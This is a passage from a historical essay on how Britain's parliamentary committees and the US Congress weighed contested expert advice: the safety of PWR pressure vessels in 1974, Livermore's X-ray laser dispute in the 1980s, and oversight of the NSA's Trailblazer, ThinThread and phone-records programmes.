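where a is the depth in metres and σ is the stress in megapascals (a megapascal is about ten atmospheres). K is the toughness of the steel, its resistance to a spreading crack, in units of megapascals times the square root of a metre. Engineers add a correction for the shape of the crack and the vessel.

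If the stress near a pipe connection is 300 and the toughness is 150 (invented round numbers), the critical depth is (1/π) × (150/300)² metres, or about 8 centimetres in a wall about 20 centimetres thick. Neutrons from the fuel make steel more brittle over the years, and cold steel is more brittle than hot. If toughness falls by half, the critical depth falls to a quarter of that, or about 2 centimetres.

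If the critical depth were greater than the wall's thickness, a growing crack would reach the outside while it was still stable. Water would leak, and the operators would notice and shut the reactor down. Engineers call this "leak before break". Cottrell told the committee that PWR vessels did not have this protection because the estimated critical depth was smaller than the wall thickness, so a vessel could burst before any leak warned the operators.

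He concluded that rapid fracture was "in principle possible" and that safety therefore depended on rigorous manufacture and on repeated, thorough ultrasonic inspection. He also wanted more research into how small cracks grow with age and corrosion, and into the shock to a hot vessel when emergency cooling water pours in. That shock stresses and chills the steel at the same time.

Cottrell's judgement was technical, but he explained it so that a layperson could see what it depended on. He gave no probability and did not call the vessels unsafe. A member who couldn't check the fracture mechanics could still ask the CEGB how small a crack its inspectors could find, and how it knew.

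### What the committee recommended

The committee's report, *The Choice of a Reactor System*, was less than four pages long. A parliamentary question in Hansard (1974) dates it to 29 January, a week after Cottrell's memorandum arrived. The committee quoted a key paragraph of Cottrell's at length. It recommended that the government not approve American light water reactors, the family that includes the PWR, on the evidence then publicly available. Where experts disagreed about safety, it wanted the reactor's supporters to prove their case "beyond all reasonable doubt".

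The Press (1974), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that the committee had urged Britain to persist with its own technology. But Palmer told the Commons that the committee "did not go beyond" concluding that the case for the switch had not been made out.

A legislature can properly decide who carries the burden of proof without knowing metallurgy. The committee's chosen standard, "reasonable doubt", was less useful. Jurors apply it to past events, whereas the question here was how small the chance of a future vessel burst had to be. The committee didn't propose a figure or say what evidence would satisfy it.

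The committee's inquiry was also thin. One member, Ian Lloyd, who said he had come to the subject with a mind "like a blank slate", accepted the conclusion but thought the scale of the investigation "utterly disproportionate" to the issues. The committee had no comprehensive evidence from the United States or Japan, and none from Sweden, which was facing the same choice. Lord Hinton, Britain's most respected nuclear engineer, sent a warning about large welded vessels. He recalled a conventional boiler drum that broke in half while a crane was lifting it, but admitted that for nine years he had seen little more than published information.

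The committee's members had interests of their own. Neave, who chaired the full committee, declared a long-standing interest in a boiler-making group, Clarke Chapman-John Thompson. According to the opposition's energy spokesman, Patrick Jenkin, that firm had done a great deal of work on the steam-generating heavy water reactor, the main British rival to the PWR. The heavy water reactor held its fuel in many separate pressure tubes, so it had no single large vessel that could burst. The Sunday Times accused the committee of bias because it had questioned the PWR's supporters harder than it questioned anyone else. Palmer replied that people who proposed to reverse decades of British policy should expect to explain themselves. That is fair, but the case for the heavy water reactor would have benefited from equally hard questioning.

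Cottrell retired that spring and became blunter. On 7 June, in a letter to the Financial Times, he wrote that he hoped public safety would never depend on "almost super-human engineering and operational qualities". In January he had described the standards that a safe vessel would require, but now he objected to any reactor that needed them.

On 10 July Varley chose the heavy water reactor. He insisted that this was no reflection on the PWR's safety, and he asked the nuclear inspectors to keep assessing the PWR. Cottrell's public doubts had made a PWR order politically very difficult. The heavy water reactor's costs then rose while electricity demand fell, and in January 1978 the government abandoned the design after spending £145 million on it. The committee had been right to distrust Hawkins's demand forecast, since by 1976 the CEGB was shutting stations it didn't need.

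### The Marshall study group

Specialists had meanwhile taken up the metallurgical question. Walter Marshall, a physicist who directed the Atomic Energy Authority's laboratory at Harwell, took a team to the United States in March 1974 to study the vessels. By May he had given ministers an interim report, which Varley described as three foolscap pages that did "not amount to very much". Jenkin had a copy. When Palmer asked whether the committee could have the full report, Varley said only that he would take note of the request. The November 1974 order re-establishing the committee, reprinted in the Select Committee on Science and Technology's *University-Industry Relations* (1976), gave it power to send for papers. But an earlier government had refused to let it see the Vinter report of 1972, an official review of the same choice between reactors.

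Jenkin told the Commons that Marshall's team provisionally thought the vessels should be safe under "normal, upset and test conditions", given very stringent quality control and subject to two points that needed more work. American engineers also had two more serious categories, "emergency" and "faulted", which included the loss of coolant that would bring cold water into a hot vessel. The provisional view therefore did not cover the thermal shock that Cottrell had singled out. Between 1978 and 1980, four American reactors had incidents that raised this concern.

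The group finished its first full report in October 1976 and presented it to engineers in San Francisco as *An Assessment of the Integrity of PWR Pressure Vessels* (1977). The group judged that a vessel was very unlikely to burst if the makers and operators met its conditions on steel, manufacture and inspection. Cottrell had said that safety depended on those same things, and the group put numbers on them. Tony Benn, by then energy secretary, told the Commons that the Atomic Energy Authority was considering what further research the recommendations required, according to Hansard (1976).

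One of the group's formulas gave the probability that inspectors would miss a crack:

P(miss) = 0.005 + 0.995 × e^(−0.113a)

where a is the depth of the crack in millimetres. For the 8-centimetre crack in the example above, the result is about 0.005, or one miss in 200. For the 2-centimetre crack it is about 0.11, or one in nine. A loss of toughness therefore does double harm, because it makes smaller cracks dangerous and inspectors are worse at finding small cracks.

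### Testing the inspectors

An ultrasonic inspector sends pulses of sound into the steel and looks for echoes. A smooth crack at an awkward angle can reflect the sound away from the probe and give almost no echo. To find out how often this happens, researchers hide flaws in a thick block, have several teams inspect it, and compare their reports with the actual flaws.

Even the last step is difficult. Fong's *Analysis of PVRC 251J Sectioning Data (1984) and Round Robin Ultrasonic Test* examined an American block 11 inches thick with 15 implanted flaws. Five teams had inspected the block under a procedure from 1968, but researchers didn't cut it up until 1984. They had to cut it to see the actual flaws, because welders may not produce the flaws they intend to implant.

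The best-known trials were run by an international programme called PISC, which began in the 1970s. In the first round, more than thirty European teams inspected three thick steel plates. Teams that kept strictly to a procedure based on the American code missed flaws large enough to matter. Other teams, which used extra probe angles or paid attention to fainter echoes, did much better. The American regulator, the NRC, also later concluded that trials in the 1970s and early 1980s had shown ultrasonic inspection to be less reliable than people had generally thought.

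These results cast doubt on the group's 1976 formula, at least for routine inspections, and confirmed that Cottrell had identified the weak point. Repeating an inspection would not reliably solve the problem, because two teams using the same probe at the same angle tend to miss the same crack.

Marshall's group kept its favourable conclusion in its second report, in 1982, but asked for more proof that inspection worked. The group wanted inspectors to demonstrate their methods on realistic test blocks, and someone independent of them to judge the results. The Atomic Energy Authority then set up a centre at Risley, in Cheshire, to do this for Britain's first PWR.

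### How independent was the group?

Marshall's group was not independent of the nuclear industry. He worked for the Atomic Energy Authority throughout, and from mid-1974 he was also chief scientist at the Department of Energy, advising the government on the industry that employed him. Benn removed him as chief scientist in June 1977, reportedly because Marshall was pressing for early reactor orders. In 1982, the year of the second report, Marshall became chairman of the CEGB, which was planning to build a PWR at Sizewell in Suffolk. Westinghouse, which hoped to sell the design, had supplied much of the information for his American visit.

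The Authority had designed the British reactors that competed with the PWR, and in 1974 its chairman, Sir John Hill, told the committee that Britain should stay with them. A verdict in Westinghouse's favour would then have gone against the Authority's own products, which offered some reassurance against bias. But by the end of July 1976, about two months before the group reported, Hill had advised Benn to replace the heavy water reactor with gas-cooled reactors or PWRs. His advice removed most of that reassurance.

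The inspection trials deserve more trust than the group's membership would suggest. Cutting the metal open shows whether a team found or missed a hidden flaw, whoever pays for the trial. The committee could not have designed or run such tests, and it had no specialists of its own to rework the fracture calculations. But it did get a paper out of Whitehall that ministers might never have published. Palmer doubted that anyone would have "uncovered" it otherwise, and he was probably right.

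It may also have drawn attention to the wrong danger. *Out of the frying pan into the PWR* (*Nature*, 1978) noted that Friends of the Earth and most American observers ranked a burst vessel far down a long list of safety problems. The vessel held in the Three Mile Island accident a year later.

Cottrell later served on a British technical advisory group on structural integrity until 1999. His membership suggests that he had come to think the standards were achievable, though it doesn't prove that he had withdrawn the objection in his letter. Sizewell B won approval in 1987 and began supplying power in 1995, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Delivering nuclear power* (2023).

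No PWR vessel anywhere has burst in roughly 10,000 reactor-years of operation. That record makes an annual risk much above 3 in 10,000 implausible, though it can't confirm a risk as low as one in a million. In 2012, inspectors with better equipment found thousands of small flaws in the vessels of two Belgian PWRs, Doel 3 and Tihange 2. The flaws dated from the forging of the steel in the 1970s. After three years of tests and argument, the Belgian regulator decided that the vessels could tolerate them.

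## A secret weapon and a dispute over its promise: the X-ray laser, 1983 to 1992

In the 1980s, physicists who disagreed about the X-ray laser could not settle the question by looking, as inspectors could when they cut open a test block to check for a crack. A nuclear explosion destroyed the laser in every full test, and the measurements were secret.

The X-ray laser was meant to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. It was developed by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, a nuclear weapons laboratory that the University of California ran for the Department of Energy. On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence against Soviet missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". With SDI money, X-ray laser work grew into Livermore's biggest research effort, according to *X-ray lasers*, a history by Nilsen, a physicist at the laboratory.

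### How a bomb could power a laser

In any laser, an outside source of energy "pumps" atoms into an excited state. Light passing an excited atom makes it release its energy as more light in the same direction, so the beam grows as it travels. With X-rays, the atoms lose their energy almost at once. In 1975 two Livermore physicists, George Chapline and Lowell Wood, estimated how long they keep it:

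t = 10⁻¹⁵ seconds × λ²

where λ is the wavelength in angstroms (ten-billionths of a metre). For green light, at 5,000 angstroms, t is 25 billionths of a second. At 14 angstroms, the wavelength that the magazine Aviation Week reported for Livermore's laser, it is about 130,000 times shorter. An X-ray of that wavelength also carries about 360 times as much energy as green light, so each atom needs roughly 45 million times the power.

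Chapline realised that a nuclear bomb could power an X-ray laser. Hecht's *The History of the X-ray Laser* dates the first success to an underground test in November 1980 and describes the weapon that Aviation Week revealed three months later. A single bomb would power about 50 thin rods, each aimed at a different missile, and each rod would fire one pulse as the bomb destroyed it.

Whether a pulse could destroy a missile depended on how much the beam spread. At distance R, a beam that spreads by an angle θ makes a spot about θR across, so a pulse of energy E delivers roughly E ÷ (θR)² to each square metre. Suppose a pulse of a million joules spreads by one part in 10,000. At 1,000 kilometres the spot is 100 metres wide, and each square metre gets 100 joules. If the beam spread a tenth as much, each square metre would get 10,000 joules. Physicists call the power within a given angle "brightness".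 Livermore's original design, Excalibur, had a set brightness goal, and in 1984 a new idea called Super-Excalibur raised the prospect of going far beyond it.

### Teller's letters and Woodruff's replies

Edward Teller, who had helped found Livermore and led the development of the hydrogen bomb, promoted the laser in Washington with Wood. Roy Woodruff, the associate director who ran Livermore's weapons work, was responsible for the laser programme and thought they were overselling it. The fullest public account of their dispute is GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988). GAO, then the General Accounting Office and now the Government Accountability Office, is a support agency, a body that works for Congress.

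On 22 December 1983, six days after a successful test, Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, that three measured factors were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Woodruff drafted a correction that changed "quantitative" to "qualitative" and denied that the laser was ready. Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, preferred that Woodruff not send it. Batzel told GAO that Keyworth was a physicist and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist".

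The difference over the measurements was smaller than it sounds. Three weeks after Teller's letter, Woodruff wrote in a memo to Keyworth and others that two of the three factors were in "excellent quantitative agreement" and only the third was qualitative. GAO could find no agreed numerical threshold between "quantitative" and "qualitative" agreement.

The disagreement about engineering mattered more. Teller, a theorist, thought the scientific question was whether such a laser could exist, so once a test had produced one, only engineering remained. Woodruff replied that many physics questions were still open, and that Livermore needed more experiments before it could assess whether a weapon was feasible.

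In December 1984 Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser. The letter to Nitze described a Super-Excalibur device the size of an executive desk that "could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force". Livermore had not yet tested Super-Excalibur in a nuclear explosion. Teller included qualifiers such as "in principle" and "considerable luck".

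Woodruff's draft reply to Nitze called such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely". He wrote that at current funding, Livermore would not reach even the original Excalibur brightness that century. About $150 million a year for several years might be enough, but a complete weapon would take longer and cost several billion dollars more. Batzel said he had no problem with Woodruff's comments on the laser, but did not want him asking Nitze for money outside the normal budget process. Woodruff again didn't send the letter. He put his case to Nitze in person for about two hours, left no document, and never reached McFarlane.

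In April 1985 Wood briefed William Casey, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and overstated the laser's energy and efficiency. Woodruff disputed the figures but could not get a meeting with Casey. The figures came from measurements that Livermore corrected that summer, because the laser's intense pulse had interacted with the measuring device and oxygen in the beryllium reflectors had added a glow of its own. The programme's leader at the time told GAO that the laboratory had also believed the figures when Wood gave them.

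### What happened to Woodruff

Woodruff gave up the post in October 1985. In a later complaint to the university, which the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987) made public, he explained that staying would have lent his "personal technical credibility" to Teller's and Wood's statements. He moved to a small unit that analysed foreign weapons. He alleged that Batzel downgraded him there to an entry-level analyst and ordered that he get no work that would give him "visibility".

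Woodruff filed his grievance with the university in April 1987 rather than calling reporters, as the General Electric engineers had. Six months later, someone anonymously mailed a copy to a group of scientists who mostly opposed SDI. Woodruff called the release "totally inappropriate" and told the newspaper that it would never learn which statements were in dispute, because they were "legitimately classified". The group also received a memo in which a university official suggested getting Woodruff to make the complaint so bureaucratic that it "wouldn't sell" on the television programme 60 Minutes.

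The university's own inquiry found "a valid difference of opinion", and a university spokesman said the Department of Energy had found no validity in the allegations. Woodruff called the department's inquiry "a quick, perfunctory look-see".

### What Congress asked first

By then Congress had already looked at the laser once. In November 1985 the Los Angeles Times had reported a flaw in the measurements, and Representatives Edward Markey and Bill Green asked GAO to investigate. GAO made part of its answer public in *SDI Program* (1986). Its investigators interviewed all the critics the newspaper had named, who were either participants in the programme or its peer reviewers. None doubted that the laser had worked, and they generally supported the research, but they had identified problems.

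GAO confirmed that Livermore had miscalculated the laser's power in past tests. It denied that the instruments had a "design flaw", but said it could not explain why in an unclassified document. Markey and Green had also asked whether Livermore should delay testing until it had better instruments. GAO thought it should not, but gave its reasons only in a classified briefing. Livermore had held its next test on 28 December 1985, during the review. According to Hecht, that test showed that the beam was dimmer than people had thought.

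The House Armed Services Committee got further in February 1986 by asking Batzel whether any quantitative data supported the desk-sized weapon. He replied that "there are no data at this stage of the game which would support that". He later told GAO that no data refuted it either, but the same is true of most untested ideas. The committee had to know what Teller had claimed to ask this question. Nitze had received that claim 14 months earlier without Woodruff's written answer.

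### The physicists' review

The American Physical Society (APS), the professional body of US physicists, had started its own study of laser and particle-beam weapons. Its chairmen were Nicolaas Bloembergen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for laser research, and Kumar Patel, the inventor of the carbon dioxide laser. According to Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*, the SDI office cooperated and the panel saw classified information. But the panel took no federal money; two foundations gave $200,000 each, and the society paid the rest. The panel included people from military laboratories, and a former Livermore director, Michael May, sat on the committee that reviewed its work.

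The panel published its conclusions in April 1987. Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis, in *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, accepted that a bomb-driven X-ray laser had worked. But they found that many of the physical concepts still needed validation before anyone could evaluate its use in missile defence, and that nobody had proved a militarily useful one was possible. The panel thought an informed decision about any of the beam weapons it studied would require at least another decade of intensive research.

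This supports Woodruff on the engineering question, more than three years after Teller declared the laser ready. George Miller, who succeeded Woodruff as associate director, also told GAO that the laser was not ready for engineering "then or now".

Secrecy shaped the panel's wording. In December 1986 the SDI office told the panel that about half of its draft was classified, and members replaced many passages with their own calculations or references to published work. The sentence about military usefulness cites and closely follows a remark that Miller made to the journal *Science* in 1985. Outsiders could have read that remark two years earlier, but the panel added an assurance, which *Physics Today* printed, that no existing secret information would invalidate its basic conclusions.

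The review also introduced a mistake about the power of existing chemical lasers, a different type of weapon. The panel's draft had given the correct figure, but the SDI office made the panel use a lower one. The office relented after Aviation Week printed the correct figure. The panel then corrected a chapter but forgot to correct its summary, which still said 200 kilowatts when the lasers had passed a megawatt. Gregory Canavan, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, noticed the error, as Physics Today (1987) reported.

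In May, Wood and Frederick Seitz, who chaired SDI's scientific advisory committee, attacked the panel before a group of House Republicans. Wood relied on Canavan's paper for the technical points and added that some of the panel's members opposed SDI. Canavan disowned that charge and said the fault was in the panel's "math". Representative Henry Hyde sent colleagues a magazine column claiming that the panel had overestimated the satellites' power needs by a factor of 30. The panel's estimate actually differed from Canavan's by about a factor of two.

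### GAO compares the letters

George Brown, a California Democrat, wrote to GAO on 26 October 1987, days after Woodruff's complaint became public. He and GAO agreed that the agency would compare what Teller and Wood had told officials with what Livermore's managers had told the same officials. GAO's staff searched laboratory records from 1981 to 1987 and interviewed the people involved and scientists whom Woodruff and Wood had each named as supporters. Brown received a classified briefing in February 1988, and an unclassified version came out in July.

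GAO found that Livermore's managers, including Woodruff, had made statements similar to most of those Woodruff objected to. The scientists it interviewed disagreed about whether the disputed statements were accurate. GAO confirmed that Woodruff had written the two letters and that Batzel had preferred that they not be sent. It did not examine how the laboratory had treated Woodruff afterwards.

The comparison was a weak test of Teller's claims. GAO judged them against the managers' statements, which it did not check, so Teller would pass if the whole laboratory was too optimistic. GAO acknowledges in an appendix that it did not determine whether either side was correct. The managers' statements also weren't independent of Teller's, since the managers began mentioning the Super-Excalibur goal to outside officials shortly after his letters of December 1984. GAO left out Teller's most extravagant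 claim, the desk-sized weapon, because it was still mainly theoretical.

GAO found that Teller's timeline for the original Excalibur matched the managers' estimates, but that the managers had never given a date for Super-Excalibur. Most of the scientists who offered an opinion thought that reaching Super-Excalibur's brightness within a few years was "conceivable or not impossible". That answer doesn't help much, because Woodruff had also called the desk-sized weapon "not impossible" before adding "but very unlikely". Brown would have learned more if each scientist had given a probability.

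The laboratory's own record also gave reason to distrust its estimates. In June 1982 its managers gave the White House Science Council's technology panel a date for reaching the Excalibur goal. By February 1983, eight months later, the date had slipped by a few years. Readers of the public version couldn't see the dates, because GAO had replaced them with bracketed phrases such as "in the foreseeable future".

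GAO also summarised an inquiry that two physicists, one of them a former Livermore director, conducted for the Department of Energy. They judged Teller and Wood optimistic, but thought both men had presented their views as personal. The officials who received the claims said they did not feel misled, though they would have said the same if Teller had successfully misled them.

### Complaints about the investigators

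In July 1988 the energy secretary, John Herrington, told reporters, "I put my money on Dr. Teller." According to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*, Herrington also wanted scientists to fight out such disputes inside the laboratory, as Woodruff had tried to do. By then Woodruff was running Livermore's work on verifying arms treaties, though he said he had noticed "subtle" attempts to keep information from him.

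Ray Kidder, a senior Livermore physicist, thought Woodruff's unsent letters were frank and balanced. In 1989 Representative Pete Stark, another California Democrat, demanded that GAO retract its "inaccurate, misleading, and biased" report. GAO refused. In a letter quoted in The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*, it conceded that some of the scientists might since have changed their minds, but said it had accurately reported what they told it. The magazine described GAO as standing by a conclusion that Teller's letters were "not unwarranted at the time". That went further than the 1988 report, which had not judged whether the letters were correct.

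Representative John Dingell, who chaired a House investigations subcommittee, sent his own staff to Livermore in March 1989. The staff complained that university lawyers had harassed laboratory employees before and during interviews, and the university issued a 36-page denial. The Scientist reported that the subcommittee was also looking into an allegation that GAO had "whitewashed" the affair.

### How the programme ended

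In later tests, Livermore failed to focus the beam, and an unfocused beam could not destroy a distant missile. By 1988 the laboratory had stopped developing the laser as a weapon, although underground tests of X-ray lasers continued until the United States halted all nuclear testing in 1992.

Woodruff had predicted that Excalibur would not be built that century if funding stayed level, and it wasn't. Livermore's estimates had assumed budgets that never materialised, so this outcome doesn't clearly refute Teller. The X-ray laser itself was real, and Soviet scientists made one too. Nilsen cites their later account of nuclear tests in 1987 that produced X-ray pulses of up to about 100,000 joules, roughly the energy in 24 grams of TNT. Livermore's technical results are still classified.

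## Two secret surveillance programmes and the intelligence committees, 2000 to 2015

A member of Congress had to write to GAO to find out what physicists had told officials about the X-ray laser, but the House Intelligence Committee had a staff member, Diane Roark, who could question the National Security Agency's (NSA) engineers directly. Roark worked for the committee from 1985 to 2002, and from 1997 she monitored the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, for the Republican majority. She had the clearances, read the agency's decision papers, and thought its biggest new project would fail.

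The House and the Senate each set up an intelligence committee in the 1970s so that a few members could examine secret programmes on behalf of the rest.

### Trailblazer and ThinThread

The NSA had developed around radio and telephone signals, and by the late 1990s it couldn't keep up with digital traffic. In Frontline's *Diane Roark*, an interview recorded in 2013, Roark recalled that the agency's managers belittled the internet as a source of intelligence right up to the attacks of 11 September 2001. But Michael Hayden, the air force general who took over the agency in 1999, agreed that something was wrong and had one team of insiders and one of outsiders examine it. Roark had feared a whitewash from the insiders, but they were harsher than the outsiders.

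Hayden chose a programme called Trailblazer and signed its charter on 24 March 2000. The agency would buy mostly commercial technology and assemble it in stages into one system for collecting, sorting, storing and searching digital traffic, with the first usable version due in 2009. Roark asked for the paper behind the decision. It showed that the agency meant to convert its old analogue systems to digital instead of starting again. She told Hayden that this wouldn't work.

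ThinThread came from a small NSA research centre run by William Binney and Ed Loomis, where Kirk Wiebe also worked. The prototype cost about $3 million and went on trial in November 2000. It concentrated on metadata, the record of who contacted whom and when. By following links from a known target, it could pick out the messages worth keeping and ignore the rest. It encrypted the identity of any American whose communications it picked up until a court approved a warrant. It also logged every use of the database, so an analyst who snooped would probably be caught.

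Hayden gave his side in a memoir, which Eddington (2017) quotes and attacks in *Did Hayden's Flawed Decisions make America More Vulnerable?* Hayden wrote that his best technical people found parts of ThinThread elegant, "but it just wouldn't scale". At the trial site in Washington State, training it on one target had taken months, and it had produced too many false alarms about harmless traffic.

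A good trial at a small site couldn't settle whether the software would be useful on a large network. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one message in a million matters, and that the software catches 99 per cent of those but also flags one in every thousand harmless messages. At a site that handles 100,000 messages a day, analysts get about 100 false alarms, which they can work through. On a network with 100 million messages a day, they get about 100,000 false alarms and 99 real ones, which is too many to work through even though the software is just as accurate.

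Installing ThinThread at more sites and counting the results would have answered the question, and Congress directed the NSA to do this. Hayden put it off, according to a Pentagon audit quoted at length in *Why is Mattis Declaring War on Whistleblowers?* (2017). Patrick Eddington, a former congressional aide, wrote that piece while suing for the full audit and is not a neutral witness. Three weeks before the September 11 attacks, one of Hayden's subordinates ended ThinThread's development.

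By then Hayden resented the engineers' dealings with Roark. In April 2000 he had sent the workforce a message that Eddington reads as a threat to anyone who took a rival plan to Congress. In his memoir he complained of technicians "going outside the chain of command" to lobby a congressional staffer. Barbara McNamara, a former deputy director of the agency, also complained about intrusive committee staff, in a 2003 statement that Aftergood (2011) quoted. Aftergood then regretted repeating it without comment. He argued in the Federation of American Scientists' *Another Word on Diane Roark and Intelligence Oversight* that intrusiveness was probably a virtue with an agency like this one.

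### What the Pentagon's auditors found

Binney, Loomis and Wiebe retired at the end of October 2001. In September 2002 they and Roark complained to the Pentagon's inspector general, who has authority over the NSA because the agency is part of the Defense Department. Thomas Drake, a senior manager who had joined the NSA on the day of the attacks, didn't sign the complaint but agreed to help from inside the agency. The four alleged that Trailblazer was wasting money, that the NSA had ignored available solutions to urgent needs, and that managers had modified or suppressed studies.

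The auditors worked from April 2003 to May 2004, with help from the inspector general's technical staff. They read three years of agency documents, including test results, and interviewed NSA employees and contractors. Many of those interviewed asked the auditors to withhold their names for fear of reprisal, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004). The auditors could hardly have had better access for investigating insider claims, and no committee of Congress had done anything like it.

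The auditors largely agreed with the complaint. They wrote that the NSA was "inefficiently using resources" on a system that could not fully exploit the available intelligence. The Project On Government Oversight's *Inspector General's Report Backs NSA Whistleblower's Allegations of Waste* quotes them as adding that the agency "may be developing a less capable" system that would take longer and cost significantly more. Eddington's less redacted copy includes their stronger statement that a cheaper and more capable solution was "already operationally available and ready for deployment".

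Calling ThinThread "ready" was generous, and a manager had some grounds to doubt that it was ready to run worldwide. An appendix summarises a formal evaluation from March 2002, in which a test team found no technical obstacle to deployment but several other problems. ThinThread had no user manual or programme plan, and users who needed help had to know somebody on the team. It had too few people with the right skills, which the testers called a serious risk. It also had no clear specification, so there was no way to determine whether it had succeeded. These problems are normal for a prototype, and money and staff could have fixed most of them.

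The NSA rejected two of the auditors' six recommendations and accepted the other four only in part. Its director replied that the world's most advanced cryptologic experts had assessed the situation and were confident. Its managers also objected to the auditors' statement about suppressed studies because it gave no source. According to emptywheel's *NSA Managers Modified or Supressed Studies on ThinThread and Trailblazer*, the auditors answered that they had documents to support the statement but had promised their sources anonymity, again for fear of reprisal. As a result, nobody outside the audit could check the claim.

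Within two months the agency had conceded more than its formal reply suggested. In February 2005 it told the auditors that a panel of the director's advisers wanted Trailblazer's plan and budget redone, and that a decision due in December 2004 would be delayed until late in the 2005 fiscal year. The Vindicator's *Report criticizes project's oversight* reported that the NSA's internal inspector general had already found overpayment and "inadequate management and oversight" of the contractors. Hayden told senators in 2005 that Trailblazer was hundreds of millions of dollars over budget and years late, and the agency abandoned it in 2006. Press estimates put the total cost above $1 billion, but the Pentagon was still withholding the figure in 2017.

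So Roark's judgement of Trailblazer held up, but her judgement of ThinThread was never fully tested. ThinThread's builders also say it would have prevented the September attacks, and Drake says a trial on old data after the attacks found traces of the plot that the NSA had missed. The NSA has never published that trial, and such traces are much easier to find once one knows what to look for.

### Searches and a prosecution

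Few people saw the audit. When the Pentagon released a version in 2011, it blacked out about 100 paragraphs. Just Security's *Whistleblower Retaliation* counted 80 of them that were marked only "unclassified".

The complainants had talked about going to the press, which Wiebe called "the nuclear option" in The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017). Drake contacted a Baltimore Sun reporter without telling the others. He later told The Washington Times (2011) that the data were unclassified. In December 2005 the New York Times separately revealed that the NSA was wiretapping without warrants, and the FBI began looking for the newspaper's sources.

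Agents searched the homes of Roark, Binney, Wiebe and Loomis on 26 July 2007, spending five hours at Roark's, and searched Drake's that November. Prosecutors later pressed Roark to plead guilty to perjury and testify against Drake, but she refused. In 2010 a grand jury indicted Drake on ten felony counts carrying up to 35 years in prison. Most of the Espionage Act charges concerned papers connected with his help to the auditors, according to the Project On Government Oversight. The case collapsed, and on 9 June 2011 (Government Executive, *A Whistleblowing Precedent*, 2011) Drake accepted a plea bargain for a misdemeanour, exceeding authorised use of a computer. He received a year's probation and community service. Drake complained of reprisal to the same inspector general, who rejected the claim in a seven-page report covering five months of the affair, he told Common Dreams (2015).

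### Why one expert was not enough

Roark could advise members but had no vote, and after September 2001 the members didn't want to restrain the NSA. She told Frontline that they feared being blamed for another attack, and that the House committee decided to give the agencies anything they wanted.

Roark was also not a disinterested judge, because she had persuaded Congress to pay for ThinThread and her best sources were its builders. A member who heard from Roark that it worked and from Hayden that it wouldn't scale was in the position of Goldman's novice with two experts. But the committee also directed an outside study of the NSA's modernisation, which concluded in July 2001 that Trailblazer was poorly executed and overly expensive. In the defence authorisation law for 2002, Congress stated that the agency had made only modest progress in the area most important to its future. Despite this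 written, independent support for Roark's view, Congress kept paying for Trailblazer for four more years.

Congress could have asked GAO for more help. In 2008 David Walker, the head of GAO, told a Senate subcommittee that the agency still had office space at the NSA but wasn't using it because GAO was getting no requests.

Roark's other discovery never reached the auditors. Soon after the attacks, Binney told her that the NSA was using part of ThinThread to collect Americans' communications in bulk, and she learned that the agency had switched off the encryption and the access log. She wrote memos to the committee's chairman, Porter Goss, and its senior Democrat, Nancy Pelosi, urging them to demand that the NSA restore both, which she believed would take minutes. She got almost no response, and gradually realised that Goss and Pelosi had already heard about the programme and promised not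 to discuss it with anyone.

The White House had limited its briefings to a handful of members, at first the chairman and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. Members rely heavily on staff for technical matters, but these members were not allowed to consult theirs. Roark knew the software better than any of them, but they could not ask her whether it needed to work this way. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, sent Vice President Cheney a handwritten letter and put a copy in a safe. He wrote that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and that, unable to consult staff or counsel, he could not fully evaluate the programme or endorse it.

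In July 2002 Roark also asked Hayden why he had removed the protections. By her account, she asked about five times before he answered, "We have the power; we don't need them." She tried to see the Chief Justice, the presiding judge of the secret surveillance court and Cheney's counsel, but all three refused. At the end of a meeting with the inspector general's staff about the complaint, she asked the three engineers whether to raise the surveillance too. Binney shook his head; the inspector general reported to the defence secretary, who knew about the surveillance.

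### How members learned about the phone records

In May 2006 one part of that surveillance, the bulk collection of telephone records, moved to a new legal basis under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. Section 215 let the government get a court order for business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, accepted that nearly every call record in the country could be relevant because terrorists' calls were among them. The court renewed its orders about every 90 days.

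The companies handed over the numbers, time and length of each call, but no content. The NSA kept the records for five years in a database that trained analysts could search, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later described. An analyst who had reasonable suspicion about a number could look at everyone it had called (one hop), everyone they had called (two) and everyone those people had called (three). If each person has 75 contacts and none overlap, three hops reach

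75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 numbers.

In 2012 the NSA started from about 300 telephone numbers. At that rate, ignoring overlaps, its analysts could have examined the records of more than 120 million telephones.

Section 215 was due to expire at the end of 2009. After a short extension, Congress renewed it in February 2010 and again in May 2011. Before the 2010 renewal, the Justice Department wrote a five-page top secret paper about the bulk programmes and asked the intelligence committees to show it to every member. In it, the department stated that the orders covered substantially all the calls the companies handled, including calls entirely within the United States. Anyone who read the whole paper would have known the main fact that shocked the public three years later.

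But the conditions made it hard to do anything with that fact. Members had to read the paper in the committee's secure rooms. They could not copy it or take their notes away. Apart from them, only cleared staff of certain committees and the leadership could see it, so an ordinary member had no aide to discuss it with. By the time of the second renewal, access had become quite uneven:

- Members of the intelligence committees, with their cleared staff, had regular briefings. They and the judiciary committees also received the court's important opinions.
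- Other senators could read an updated version of the paper.
- Other House members could not, because their intelligence committee didn't pass on the offer. It held classified briefings instead. More than ninety House members had won their first election in November 2010 and had never had a chance to read the earlier version.

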